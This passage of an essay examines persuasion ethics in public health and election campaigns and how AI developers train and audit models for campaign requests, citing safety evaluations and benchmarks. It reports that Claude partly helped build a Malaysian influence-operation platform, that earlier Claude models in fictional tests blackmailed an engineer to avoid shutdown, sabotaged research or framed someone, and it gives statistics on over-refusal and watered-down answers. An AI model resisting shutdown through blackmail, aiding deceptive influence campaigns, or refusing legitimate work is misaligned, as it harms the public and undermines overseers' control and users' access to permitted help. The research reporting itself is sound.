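In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to about its 61st percentile. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear backfired. Fear worked better when the message recommended something people do once, such as getting vaccinated, than when it recommended something they must keep doing, such as exercising.

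Across 21 comparisons, more fear didn't work better than a moderate amount. The difference was −0.05 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of −0.34 to 0.24, so there could be a real difference in either direction. Efficacy statements, which tell people that they can take the recommended step or that it will protect them, did help. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) goes further, finding that threat had no effect unless efficacy was high. It covers only six studies, all of which varied threat and efficacy separately and measured behaviour. Six studies are too few to prove that fear fails without efficacy, but both analyses support telling a frightened parent exactly what to do next.

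There is little evidence on whether fear appeals get more people vaccinated. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles, most of which found that fear improved outcomes such as attitudes and intentions. Only one measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found no difference in uptake between tetanus flipcharts with and without a fear appeal. Intentions can be a poor guide to uptake in other campaigns too. In the trial in *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, some nudges made people more likely to say they would get vaccinated, but none detectably increased the number who did.

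In Google DeepMind's experiments, by contrast, people were more likely to switch health supplements when the model had been told to manipulate them, but the supplements were imaginary. A department therefore has little evidence that a more gruesome photograph or a manipulative script would get more children vaccinated. Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015) reports that Dolores Albarracín, who worked on the fear analysis with Tannenbaum, advised against using fear alone and thought teaching people the skills to change would usually work better.

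### Letters about the neighbours

Shaming can work much better than a plain message. For *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (2008), Gerber, Green and Larimer randomly divided 180,002 households into five groups before Michigan's August 2006 primary. Four groups of about 20,000 households each got a different letter, and the remaining households got none.

| Letter | Turnout |
|---|---|
| No letter | 29.7% |
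| A reminder that voting is a civic duty | 31.5% |
| The reminder, plus a notice that researchers would check whether the recipients voted | 32.2% |
| The reminder, plus a chart of who in the household had voted in past elections | 34.5% |
| The reminder, plus a chart that also covered the neighbours | 37.8% |

The last two letters said an updated chart would follow the election. The neighbours letter raised turnout by 8.1 points, more than four times as much as the plain reminder. Each copy cost 30 cents to print and send, or $1.93 per extra vote, compared with roughly $20 for a typical door-to-door campaign. Repeating it might not work as well. J-PAL, a research centre for such trials, reports in its summary *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States* that the excitement of the 2008 presidential election overshadowed the effect.

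The neighbours letter used public records, so neither the law nor a rule against deception would obviously forbid it. But it gave people no better reason to vote than the plain letter did. It worked because they expected their neighbours to find out whether they had voted. Many recipients phoned to demand removal from the mailing list. About 62 of every 100 people who got the letter still didn't vote. If a woman stayed at home because she was ill, a chart would show her neighbours that she hadn't voted, but not why. Gerber and colleagues wrote that they did not advocate shaming, but thought campaigns would adopt it because of its low cost.

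A defender could argue that voting is a duty and that people should answer to their neighbours for it. Italy once posted non-voters' names outside the town hall, but a national rule applies to everyone, whereas a private group chooses who gets its letters. Gerber and colleagues left out households likely to vote in the Democratic primary because it had few real contests. A partisan group could leave out the same households to help its own side win. Raising turnout therefore isn't always a neutral cause, and an assistant can't tell from the letter whether the sender is neutral.

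A health department could copy the method by telling each street which of its children lacked the measles vaccine. That might well raise uptake, but it would also publish children's medical records and expose those who can't have the vaccine to their neighbours' anger. If preventing measles can't justify that letter, raising turnout hardly justifies sending people a chart of their neighbours' voting records. The assistant should decline to make the chart and offer a letter with the date, the polling place and a suggestion to plan when to go. It could also show a voter her own record in a letter that only she will open, a version that Gerber and colleagues didn't test.

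### Britain's advice on personal threat

The case for harsher methods is strongest in a deadly epidemic. In a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), a member of the Behavioural Insights Team, which advised the British government, described being asked in February 2020 to help the public recognise how severe the virus was without causing panic. By 22 March, the day before the lockdown, some advisers thought people weren't worried enough. In *Options for increasing adherence to social distancing measures, 22 March 2020* (2020), SPI-B, the behavioural science group of the government's scientific advisory committee, advised raising the sense of personal threat among "those who are complacent, using hard-hitting emotional messaging", and telling them what they could do to reduce the danger.

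SPI-B thought that some people might feel safe because few people like them were dying. If so, a healthy student may have judged her own risk correctly, and frightening her about it would have replaced an accurate belief with a false one. But she may have been wrong about the danger she posed to her grandmother. The same paper recommended explaining people's responsibility to others, which would have corrected that mistake.

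SPI-B also rated appeals to responsibility and positive messages about protective action as highly as raising personal threat on acceptability, cost and expected effectiveness. It expected the first two to have positive side effects, but said those of raising personal threat "could be negative". SPI-B meant the options to work together, so the scores don't show that fear was unnecessary, but they do give a reason to soften the fear messages before the other two. SPI-B warned that it had written the paper quickly and that much of the evidence was new and not peer-reviewed.

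Researchers still disagree about whether officials should frighten people for their own good. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* sets out the dispute, including ethical objections to deliberately evoking fear, and cites a review of 93 studies in which messages about the benefits of preventing infectious disease persuaded people better than messages about losses. But the danger was real. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* rejects the criticism that the lockdown was wrong and finds that, without it, the virus would have caused an unacceptable loss of life.

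That finding supports the lockdown, but it doesn't justify every way of talking about it. It is also hard to tell how much the messages achieved. SPI-B reported on 1 April, in *Easing restrictions on activity and social distancing* (2020), that adherence was high, but the lockdown had become compulsory by then.

Another pandemic message frightened people away from help they needed. The Independent's *Government's 'stay at home' messaging may have cost thousands of lives* (2026) reports the inquiry's conclusion that the slogan "stay home, protect the NHS, save lives" suggested that healthcare was closed. Some people avoided hospital even in life-threatening emergencies. Cabinet Office officials wrote the slogan without input from health leaders. An assistant helping with an alarming leaflet should consider what else a frightened reader might do, such as keeping a sick child away from a clinic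 for fear of catching measles there, and make sure the leaflet tells her what to do instead.

### A sham vaccination drive in Pakistan

In early 2011, the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and wanted DNA from the children there to confirm it. It recruited a Pakistani doctor to run a hepatitis B vaccination drive as cover, using health workers who didn't know its purpose. The Guardian exposed the scheme that July. The Pakistani Taliban had long spread rumours that vaccines were a plot to sterilise Muslims, and they could now cite a vaccination drive that really had been a cover. Scientific American reported that villagers near the Afghan border chased genuine vaccination workers away as spies.

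Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, estimated the damage from survey records on 18,795 young children. They counted a child as vaccinated only if the interviewer saw it on a vaccination card. They compared children born before and after the news, across districts with different levels of support for Islamist parties. Parents in districts with more support were more likely to hear and believe the Taliban. Vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% in districts at the 90th percentile of support relative to those at the 10th.

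The health service hadn't cut back its vaccination drives in those districts, so the fall seems to have come from parents. It was larger for girls, the main subject of the sterilisation rumours. Parents also became less likely to take a sick child to a formally trained doctor. As far as Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann know, the vaccines in the CIA's drive were safe. The lie was about the purpose of the visit, but parents came to doubt the medicine and the people who gave it.

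Their comparison can't separate the effect of the ruse from that of the propaganda that exploited it, and a false sentence in a leaflet is a far smaller betrayal than espionage. But a department that lies about local vaccination rates also lets its opponents truthfully accuse it of deception. Suppose 10,000 children in a district are due for the vaccine, and a false claim that most families vaccinate raises uptake by one percentage point, or 100 children. If exposure would later cut uptake by five points, or 500 children, the lie does more harm than good on average once the chance of exposure passes one in five. These numbers are invented, but a reporter can easily check local vaccination rates. If an assistant wrote the same lie for fifty departments and one was caught, people would have reason to doubt all fifty.

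### Which claims about other parents are true

Before drafting the measles leaflet, the assistant should ask for the local vaccination rate, which children it covers and the number of recent cases. Suppose 85% of the district's five-year-olds have had both doses. "Most families here vaccinate" is true of the district, but parents at a school where only 40% of pupils have had the vaccine will probably take "here" to mean the school. The leaflet shouldn't turn 85% into "nearly everyone". It can say that 85 of every 100 five-year-olds in the district have had both doses, and the department can leave that line out of the copies for that school.

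If the rate is 45%, the assistant can't fix the line by replacing "most" with a better word, but it could look for a different fact. Perhaps 80% of parents in a proper local survey say they want the vaccine for their child, but many can't get to a clinic during working hours. The leaflet could report that and announce evening appointments, which would probably help more than the statistic. It could also say that nine in ten parents who spoke to a nurse went on to vaccinate. Even if true, that claim would be weaker, because parents who ring a nurse may already have been partly persuaded. A rise from 44% to 45% is also too small to present as a trend.

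With uptake at 45%, the leaflet can't reassure parents that most others vaccinate, and printing the figure on its own might suggest that skipping the vaccine is normal. The department can leave the figure out without deceiving anyone, as long as staff give it to parents who ask and nothing else in the leaflet implies that uptake is high. It can also print the figure as a warning. Low uptake makes an alarming message about measles more accurate, because the disease will spread more easily once it arrives if more than half of local children lack protection.

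### How frightening the leaflet should be

The right amount of fear depends on how likely a child is to catch measles and how ill it could make her. Suppose that, during an outbreak, one unvaccinated child in 20 will catch it this year, and one in ten of those will need hospital treatment. An unvaccinated child then has a one in 200 chance of ending up in hospital. If there are no cases nearby and the chance of catching it is only one in 5,000, the chance of ending up in hospital falls to one in 50,000. A leaflet headed "Measles is spreading at your child's school" is fair during the outbreak but false when there are no cases nearby. The department should therefore date the leaflet and withdraw it when the outbreak ends. Between outbreaks, it can still explain that a child vaccinated now will probably be protected before the next one starts.

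A better draft for the outbreak, with invented local details, might begin like this:

> Measles is spreading in our district. Since 1 March, 31 children have caught it and six have needed hospital treatment. None of the six had been vaccinated. We have booked your child in at Mill Street clinic at 4.30 on Tuesday 12 May. Call us to change or cancel the appointment, or to talk to a nurse first. If your child has a weakened immune system, please call us before you come. If your child already seems ill, call your doctor now rather than waiting for the appointment.

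Below that, the leaflet would show, in the same type size, how many of every 10,000 children who catch measles suffer serious harm from it, and how many of every 10,000 who get the vaccine suffer serious harm from the vaccine. The department's doctors should supply both numbers, because the assistant might get them wrong and few parents would notice. The leaflet would also name the department and state its aim of getting more children vaccinated.

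The appointment must be real. It may also raise vaccination more than any choice of words, since Milkman and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which automatically booking appointments for people raised vaccination by almost 12 percentage points.

The department's chatbot could use the same facts, but it shouldn't call parents and argue until they agree. It could answer parents who contact it, disclose that it is an AI, give a source for each medical claim and transfer parents to a nurse on request. If a parent says no, it should explain how to book later and end the conversation.

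## How a model could be trained to apply the line

The assistant could draft a fair measles leaflet because the department told it the local vaccination rate. Many users will provide less information, so a developer has to train its model on requests that leave out important facts.

### What a request reveals

A user may type the wording he wants, describe the audience, attach a list of recipients and explain how he will send the message. If the ballot organiser uploads a spreadsheet with a column headed "lives alone, nervous" and asks for a burglary letter to those people, the request shows whom he is targeting and why. It usually doesn't show whether his figures are true, who is paying him or what he will do with the letter next month. OpenAI points out that a model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction and rarely has information about safeguards elsewhere.

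An assistant can work around some of these gaps. It can leave a blank for a figure when it doesn't know whether the claim is true, and end the letter with a line for the sponsor's name when it doesn't know who is paying. A determined liar will fill in both falsely, but he will have to write the lie himself.

Later use is harder to deal with, because a user could ask for a list of local worries on Monday, a letter on Tuesday and fifty rewrites in different voices on Wednesday, and each request would look harmless on its own. Askell and colleagues recognise that users may split up a harmful task in this way. They also tell Claude that it needn't act as the last line of defence, because Anthropic and the businesses that build on the model have their own safeguards. So a model should judge the requests in one conversation together, and the company should look for patterns across conversations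 and accounts.

Sometimes a campaign's purpose is clear even when the user's wording doesn't reveal it. Anthropic's report on misuse describes a commercial election platform, aimed at Malaysia, that Anthropic linked to a technology company in Istanbul. The platform managed about a thousand fake accounts on X and ran an invented news site. It used census data and millions of voter records to exploit divisions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 constituencies. One setting controlled how many artificial views each politician's account would receive. Claude refused some requests, including ones that openly evoked a psychological operation, but it still helped build much of the platform. This suggests that a model may react more to alarming words than to what the work would do.

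One operation can't show how often this happens, and Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable. But it is hard to think of an innocent reason for a setting for artificial views, whatever the user calls it. Alarming words can also make a model too cautious. A nurse who asks for "a fear campaign for hesitant mums" may want the same leaflet as a colleague who more carefully asks for "risk communication".

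### Written rules and trained judgment

A developer could write a rule that forbids fake views. Askell and colleagues list several advantages of rules: people can predict what the model will do, violations are easier to spot, and users find it harder to talk the model out of them. But rules fail in situations nobody foresaw, so Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate judgment. It reserves firm rules for cases where mistakes would be very costly, where judgment may not be robust enough, or where a flexible standard would encourage people to manipulate the model. Claude has seven absolute prohibitions, including ones on biological weapons and attacks on power grids, and none of them concerns ordinary advertising or campaigning.

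Anthropic also worries that a narrow rule can teach a model something broader than its author intended. If Claude learned to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when that didn't help the person, it might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to. Similarly, a model that learned never to write "only 3 left" might start to treat selling as slightly shady and add warnings to a bakery's honest advert.

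OpenAI makes a stronger case for written rules. A more intelligent model won't necessarily make the right trade-offs, because people disagree about values. It may estimate more accurately how many voters a letter will frighten, but it would still need a standard for how much fear is acceptable. And if its only rule were "be helpful and safe", people outside the company would have no specific rule to dispute. OpenAI compares its Model Spec to a written constitution, which still needs rulings on particular cases.

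Campaign requests call for both rules and judgment. A rule works well against invented customers and citizens, because the request often shows that the user wants them invented, and the honest exceptions, such as characters in a novel, are easy to state. A rule about fear would work badly. For example, a limit of one frightening sentence per leaflet would rule out a fair account of a measles outbreak but allow a frightening lie if it fit in one sentence.

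### Claude's own influence and the user's campaign

Askell and colleagues set a strict standard for how Claude itself may influence people. It may share evidence, give demonstrations and make well-reasoned arguments. It may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it may not use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. They also warn that Claude may be manipulating someone if it wouldn't be comfortable telling them how it is trying to influence them, or if it expects they would be upset to find out.

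When Claude helps other people write campaigns, its rules on avoiding harm apply instead. Claude may compile a research report on manipulation tactics, but it should not help someone manipulate another person into self-harm. For requests in between, it should weigh how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it would affect, how vulnerable they are and whether it is reversible. Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. They also call large-scale election disinformation an illegitimate way to gain power, so Claude has a reason to take the organiser's false claims more seriously than the shop owner's.

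A developer therefore has to train both how the model treats its own user and how it writes for other audiences. A model that has learned never to rush its user may still write a page that rushes shoppers, because its training conversations may not have included any shoppers. But if the developer told it to hold its copywriting to the standard for its own speech, it might refuse to write a one-sided campaign speech, even though everyone in the audience would recognise it as one-sided. The training examples need to include people outside the conversation and show when their interests should change the answer.

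### From a specification to training examples

OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a target and deliberately leaves out how it trains models to reach it. The company usually writes the specification for behaviour it expects to achieve within about three months. Models can fall short because training lags behind the text, accidentally teaches something else or can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reason. For example, it could learn to decline any request containing the word "scarcity". It would then correctly refuse every training example with a fake stock count, but it would also refuse an honest shop that wanted to report its real stock.

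Anthropic uses its constitution more directly. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses it to produce synthetic training examples and rank a model's responses. Neither company has published a full method for training a model to handle campaign requests, but a developer could build one in five steps.

The developer would start by writing a policy short enough for people to argue about. One version might be: "Help people persuade. Don't invent facts, speakers or supporters. If you can't tell whether a claim is true, mark it as one to use only if it is true. Don't add pressure that serves only to stop people thinking. Tell the user what you have left out." This policy combines the deception view with part of the manipulation view. A developer with another view could write a different policy and follow the same steps.

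Next, it would collect pairs of requests that differ in only one way. In most pairs, the difference is a fact that should change the answer. The rest differ only in tone or political side, and both requests should get equally helpful answers.

| Request | First version | Second version | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only 3 left" | The owner has three coats | She has three hundred | Yes |
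| Fifty posts | Fifty volunteers will adapt and post them | One man will post them from fifty accounts | Yes |
| "Most families here vaccinate" | The local rate is 85% | It is 45% | Yes |
| A letter about burglary | Every home in a high-crime district gets it | Only people marked as nervous get it | Yes |
| A coat page | "Use scarcity psychology" | "Mention that stock is low" | No |
| A speech on a ballot measure | For the measure | Against it | No |

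The pairs stop a model from doing well by declining every request. It would be right to decline the case with three hundred coats but wrong to decline the one with three, so the developer should reward it only when it gets both right.

For each request, people or a stronger model would then draft several answers and grade them against the policy. The answers should include a good one, one that is too cautious and one that does whatever the user asked. Graders also need to know which facts the assistant had, because an answer that trusts an owner who says she has three coats isn't bad just because she was lying.

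In the fourth step, the developer would train the model to imitate the good answers and to explain what makes them good. It could follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the highly graded kinds more likely. Finally, it would test the model on subjects kept out of training, such as gym memberships, charity appeals and school board elections. If the model handles coat campaigns well but invents members for a gym campaign, it has not learned to apply the line to new subjects.

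### What happened when Anthropic taught reasons

Some evidence for including the explanations comes from work on a different problem. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) looked at fictional tests in which earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved in one of these ways 22% of the time across the three tests.

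Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation. The rate fell only to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much training text.

Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice, produced the same improvement. This set contained 3 million tokens, the word fragments that models read, compared with 85 million in the set of temptations. Training on the advice also improved the model's behaviour more in a broader test of misconduct.

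To make these conversations, Claude wrote a user's message, improved it and drafted a reply. It then reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote the reply. Without the final rewrite, the misconduct rate was 19%. Without the step that improved the user's message, the rate was 2%, which was no clear difference from the full process. A developer working on campaign requests would therefore do well to put most of its effort into the replies.

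The advice conversations resemble the coat request, because in both a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm. But the tests measured whether Claude itself would do something terrible, which it should always refuse to do. A model should help with most of the shop owner's page and change a few things, and a low blackmail rate doesn't show that it can find those changes. The experiments also mainly used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why some of the methods worked. Their results justify trying to teach a model the reasons behind a campaign policy, but they don't show how many fake stock counts this would prevent.

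Two of their practical findings probably carry over better. First, training on examples that closely resembled the tests raised the scores without improving the model's behavior more widely, which is a reason to test on subjects left out of training. Second, more varied training helped. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in avoiding harm had used plain chats, and the model then misbehaved when it could act through software tools. In experiments on Claude Sonnet 4's base model, adding tool descriptions to some of the chats sped up improvement on the tests, even though the tasks didn't require the tools. Training for campaign requests should likewise include programming jobs, since the people behind the election platform aimed at Malaysia had Claude build dashboards as well as write text.

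Because the reasoning in these examples was part of what the user would read, a model trained on them might discuss its values at length when someone only wanted a web page. Askell and colleagues count unrequested lectures and unnecessary caveats as faults. The developer could limit the copywriting examples to a sentence of explanation and keep the long explanations in advice conversations, where the user has asked what is fair, and in documents that the model reads during training. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents about Claude's constitution, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

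### The coat sale in full

Suppose the shop owner adds two things to her original request. She wants the clock to restart for each new visitor, and she wants quotes from three happy customers, which the assistant should make up. Under the policy above, the assistant could sort her request like this:

| What she wants | Decision | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| A headline and a description | Do | Writes them, with blanks for the material, sizes and price |
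| A countdown to the end of the sale | Do if true | Sets the clock to the date and time she gives |
| "Only 3 left" | Do if true | Connects the number to her inventory |
| "Everyone in your town is buying" | Decline as worded | Offers a line with the number of local buyers |
| A clock that restarts for each visitor | Decline | Uses the clock for the whole sale |
| Three invented customers | Decline | Leaves room for real quotes |

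The fourth row is the most debatable, since people who would leave the decision to the user and the law would probably accept "everyone" as sales talk. Few of them would defend the invented customers, because consumer law often forbids fake reviews.

A good answer might read:

> Here's your page, with brackets for the details I don't have: "Warm winter coats, now [price]. [Material], sizes [smallest] to [largest]. Sale ends [day and time]. Only [number] left. [Number] people in [town] have bought one this winter." Connecting the stock line to your inventory will keep it accurate, and the countdown should end when the sale does. I've left out the restarting clock and the made-up quotes because shoppers would believe them. If you send me a few comments from real customers, I'll add them.

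The owner could publish this after a few minutes' work. It shows her what is missing without any accusation. Questions don't delay the page, because she can answer them by filling in the brackets.

A preachy answer might read:

> Countdown clocks and low-stock messages exploit cognitive biases and can push people into buying things they don't need. Have you considered how your customers would feel? I'd be glad to help you write a post about mindful shopping instead.

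This treats a real deadline as a trick and leaves the owner without a page. The answer that simply complies has the opposite fault:

> Hurry! Only 3 left, and everyone in your town is buying! "The warmest coat I've ever owned," says Sarah. Your price expires in 4:59.

Sarah doesn't exist, and the assistant doesn't know whether the rest is true. But the copy is lively and does what the owner asked, so graders might give it the top mark if they considered only how pleased the owner would be.

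Grading on several criteria would help, but the developer would have to decide how much each one counts. Suppose an answer gets one point each for giving the owner a usable page, avoiding unfounded claims, being open about what it left out, and not lecturing. The good answer gets four points. The preachy answer gets two, because it makes no false claim about the coats and openly offers something else. The compliant answer also gets two, because it provides a usable page without a lecture. Training on those totals would treat the two bad answers as equally bad. An answer should lose more than one point for inventing the customer Sarah, because she would deceive shoppers even if every owner who asked for her had exactly three coats.

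In the paired request, the owner mentions that she has three hundred coats and wants the stock line anyway. The assistant should then leave the line out and briefly say why. It could offer "Every size in stock" instead, if that is true. Askell and colleagues allow Claude to stay more wary after a user reveals a harmful purpose, so the assistant might also take more care with her other claims, but it should still write her page.

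### Who should settle disputed cases

A developer's staff will usually decide whether "everyone in your town" counts as deception and how many points a response should lose for lecturing, but the public can contribute. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method in which members of the public draw up principles on an online platform and researchers then train a model to follow them.

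For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to between five and twenty prompts, and OpenAI compared these rankings with those of a model applying the company's own rules, the Model Spec. The rankings mostly agreed, but political content was one of the areas where they differed. According to LLMBase, a website about AI models, many participants supported more tailored political content, but OpenAI kept its restrictions because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting.

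OpenAI had a fair reason not to follow the participants' rankings directly. Participants ranked answers to individual prompts without necessarily thinking about the effects on society, and someone who sees a single well-written letter to parents can't tell that thirty-nine other groups are getting different letters. But OpenAI could have shown participants all forty letters and asked them again. It also didn't check its final proposals with them, so it can't be sure it understood what they wanted.

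The survey also asked people to judge how a chatbot should answer a user. Someone might think an assistant should write whatever letter the organiser wants and still resent receiving it herself. A developer could show the request to half of a panel and only the finished letter to the other half. If the first group approved and the second objected, the developer would know it had to choose between users and their audience, and that clearer wording alone wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

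Public views can also become grading criteria. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used about 15,000 criteria that participants had written or rated for 986 prompts, some of them based on OpenAI's rule against targeted political manipulation. When the researchers scored new answers against these criteria, the higher-scoring answer matched an individual's preference a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It matched the group's combined ranking about 75% of the time. The criteria are therefore useful for predicting what the group wants but much less useful for predicting what any one person wants.

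Combining people's views can hide a disagreement. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Participants wanted the response to keep to the advantages and leave out moral commentary, but they also wanted it to discuss the effects on women. The short list of criteria drawn from their views included only the second request. A developer that built its grading for campaign requests this way could unintentionally reward the unrequested caveats that annoy users. It should keep the full set of views, have a person resolve such conflicts, and publish the reasons.

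Publishing only helps if people can understand what they read. Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude and warned that it puts precision ahead of accessibility. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany objects that Anthropic had no good reason to assume the public wouldn't care about the details, and should have produced a version better suited to them. For campaign requests, the table of coat elements might be enough, since a shop owner could read it in a minute and say which row she thinks is wrong.

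The developer would also have to survey the public more than once. OpenAI reports, in an update on projects it funded to gather public input, that many teams found that opinions changed often, even from day to day. A survey taken the week after a fake-review scandal might produce a much stricter coat page than one taken a month earlier, so a developer should wait to see whether a change in opinion lasts before retraining a model on it.

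## How to check whether a model keeps to the line

After training a model on coat pages and ballot letters, a developer still has to check whether the training worked. Counting how often the model refuses harmful requests is not enough, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

An audit should therefore measure how often the model helps when it shouldn't and how often it refuses when it should help. It should also check whether opposing causes get equally good help, and whether the model stays consistent through long conversations and tasks it carries out with software tools. For example, a model may refuse to invent fifty supporters when the ballot organiser asks in his first message, then invent them ten at a time after an hour of friendly work on his speech.

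### Anthropic's election tests

Anthropic tested its models on 600 election prompts from April 2026. Half were harmful, including attempts to generate election misinformation. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 100% on the whole set and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 99.8%, or one mistake. Both did worse when simulated users worked towards an influence operation step by step, with Opus 4.7 responding appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%.

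In Anthropic's test of autonomous influence campaigns, the latest models refused nearly every task when their training and safeguards were in place. The two models that completed more than half the tasks did so without their safeguards. An audit needs to test a model both with and without safeguards, because the first test measures what the model is willing to do and the second measures what someone could get from it by defeating the safeguards.

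Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, gives newer results from September. Mythos 5.1 failed on one of the 300 harmful election requests and refused none of the legitimate ones. In a test of longer election conversations, which Anthropic introduced in July, it behaved appropriately 90% of the time, plus or minus five points.

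A new test of influence operations uses 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, in which a simulated user gradually reveals a deceptive aim. Some requests look like ordinary work, such as debugging code or sorting posts, and partial help counts as a failure. This is a sensible change because Claude's help with the Malaysian election platform was largely programming. Reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 would write the legitimate messages for a social media campaign, but would not write the posting schedule and account histories that would have made the campaign's accounts look like independent people. However, it sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation.

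The newer test of autonomous campaigns was less informative. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because a version of the model without safeguards scored too high for the test to separate strong models from stronger ones, and because the people it tried to influence were simulated. Counting manipulative cues wouldn't be an adequate substitute, since Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of these cues doesn't reliably predict their effect on people.

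### What 300 prompts can show

If a model's true failure rate on harmful election requests is 1%, it has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of getting through 300 of them without a failure. No failures in 300 prompts is therefore good evidence against a rate much above 1%, but it can't show that the rate is close to zero. Getting the same assurance about a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts without a failure. Mythos 5.1 failed once in 300 prompts, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%. Its predecessor had no failures, but a difference of one prompt is no evidence that the newer model is worse.

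The calculation also assumes that the prompts are a random sample of the harmful requests the model will receive. Anthropic based its prompts on how people really talk to Claude about elections, but someone who wants fake supporters can keep rewording the request until it works. If Opus 4.7 handles 94% of such conversations properly and each attempt is independent, a user who tries five times has about a 27% chance of getting improper help at least once. In practice, a request that fails once is more likely to fail again, though the user also learns from each refusal.

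### When most refusals are mistakes

Suppose an assistant receives a million campaign requests, of which 10,000 (1%) are unacceptable. It declines 94% of the unacceptable requests and 2% of the rest. It therefore refuses 9,400 requests correctly and 19,800 wrongly, and helps with 600 that it should have declined. About two thirds of its refusals are wrong.

A rate of 2% is plausible, since Mythos 5.1 refused 2.1% of the prompts in Anthropic's separate test of political even-handedness. Right refusals would outnumber wrong ones only if the developer got the rate below 0.95%. If only one request in a thousand were unacceptable, a model with the 2% rate would make 940 right refusals and 19,980 wrong ones.

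We can't tell from these totals which mistake is worse. A shop owner who gets a wrong refusal may lose ten minutes, while one of the 600 could be running a thousand fake accounts. An auditor should publish both counts and describe the worst cases of each, because a single accuracy figure would mostly reflect the 970,200 acceptable requests that the model handled well.

### Refusing propaganda and refusing politics

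In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) measured both mistakes in 17 models. Each week they take 50 claims from media and officials linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states and ask each model, in four ways, for content that promotes them. They exclude claims that a fact-checking model rated true from the scores. For comparison, they ask for posts about 50 uncontroversial facts, such as that France hosted the 2024 Summer Olympics, and 50 well-documented criticisms of China. The table gives the share of answers that repeated the claim at full strength or made it stronger.

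| Model | State-linked claims | Uncontroversial facts | Documented criticism of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 13% | 70% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (DeepSeek) | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| Ministral 14B (Mistral) | 91% | 96% | 98% |

Ministral 14B wrote almost anything it was asked to, and 62% of its answers to the state-linked claims made those claims more harmful, for instance by inventing details. DeepSeek V4 Flash declined far more often when the subject was China's government, even though the criticisms were accurate. An auditor who tested it only on those criticisms would have thought it cautious.

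Opus 5's results are harder to interpret. It refused only 0.17% of the legitimate requests in Anthropic's election test, but in Quelle and colleagues' test it wrote full-strength posts for just 70% of the uncontroversial facts. The prompts differed, and Anthropic counts only answers in which the model declines to engage as failures, whereas Quelle and colleagues also count watered-down posts. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, lost marks for adding unrequested advice about journalism ethics. A health department that asked for a leaflet and got such advice would have some reason to call it over-refusal, so an audit should report weakened answers alongside outright refusals.

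### Testing models against their makers' rules

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six companies against the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-4.1 wrote the test prompts, of which the study kept 20 per rule, and models judged the answers. The main test was whether a company's model, judging its own answers, would find that they followed the company's rules. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's Model Spec but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. The models are now out of date, so that score is a poor guide to what the ballot organiser would get today. But the result shows that a model can have a respectable average and still be weak on the rule that matters most for a campaign.

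OpenAI has since published its own test, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which used 596 prompts and found compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. The prompts cover 225 clauses of the Model Spec, an average of fewer than three per clause. They are everyday requests, with no attempts to trick the model and no long conversations or agent tasks.

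Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, reported that GPT-4o did much worse, failing 70.7% of the firm rules in the Model Spec that applied to it. They tested each rule with a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to pressure the model. Those tests probably explain part of the gap, as does the choice of rules, since Rhodes and Singer focused on firm rules while Guo and Wolfe counted every clause. Neither figure is the model's true compliance rate, since an organiser who asks once and accepts the answer will see something closer to Guo and Wolfe's result than one who argues.

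Rhodes and Singer also point out that their main score leaves out prompts the model declines to answer, so a model can raise its score by refusing selectively. They propose measuring over-refusal separately.

### After the model agrees to help

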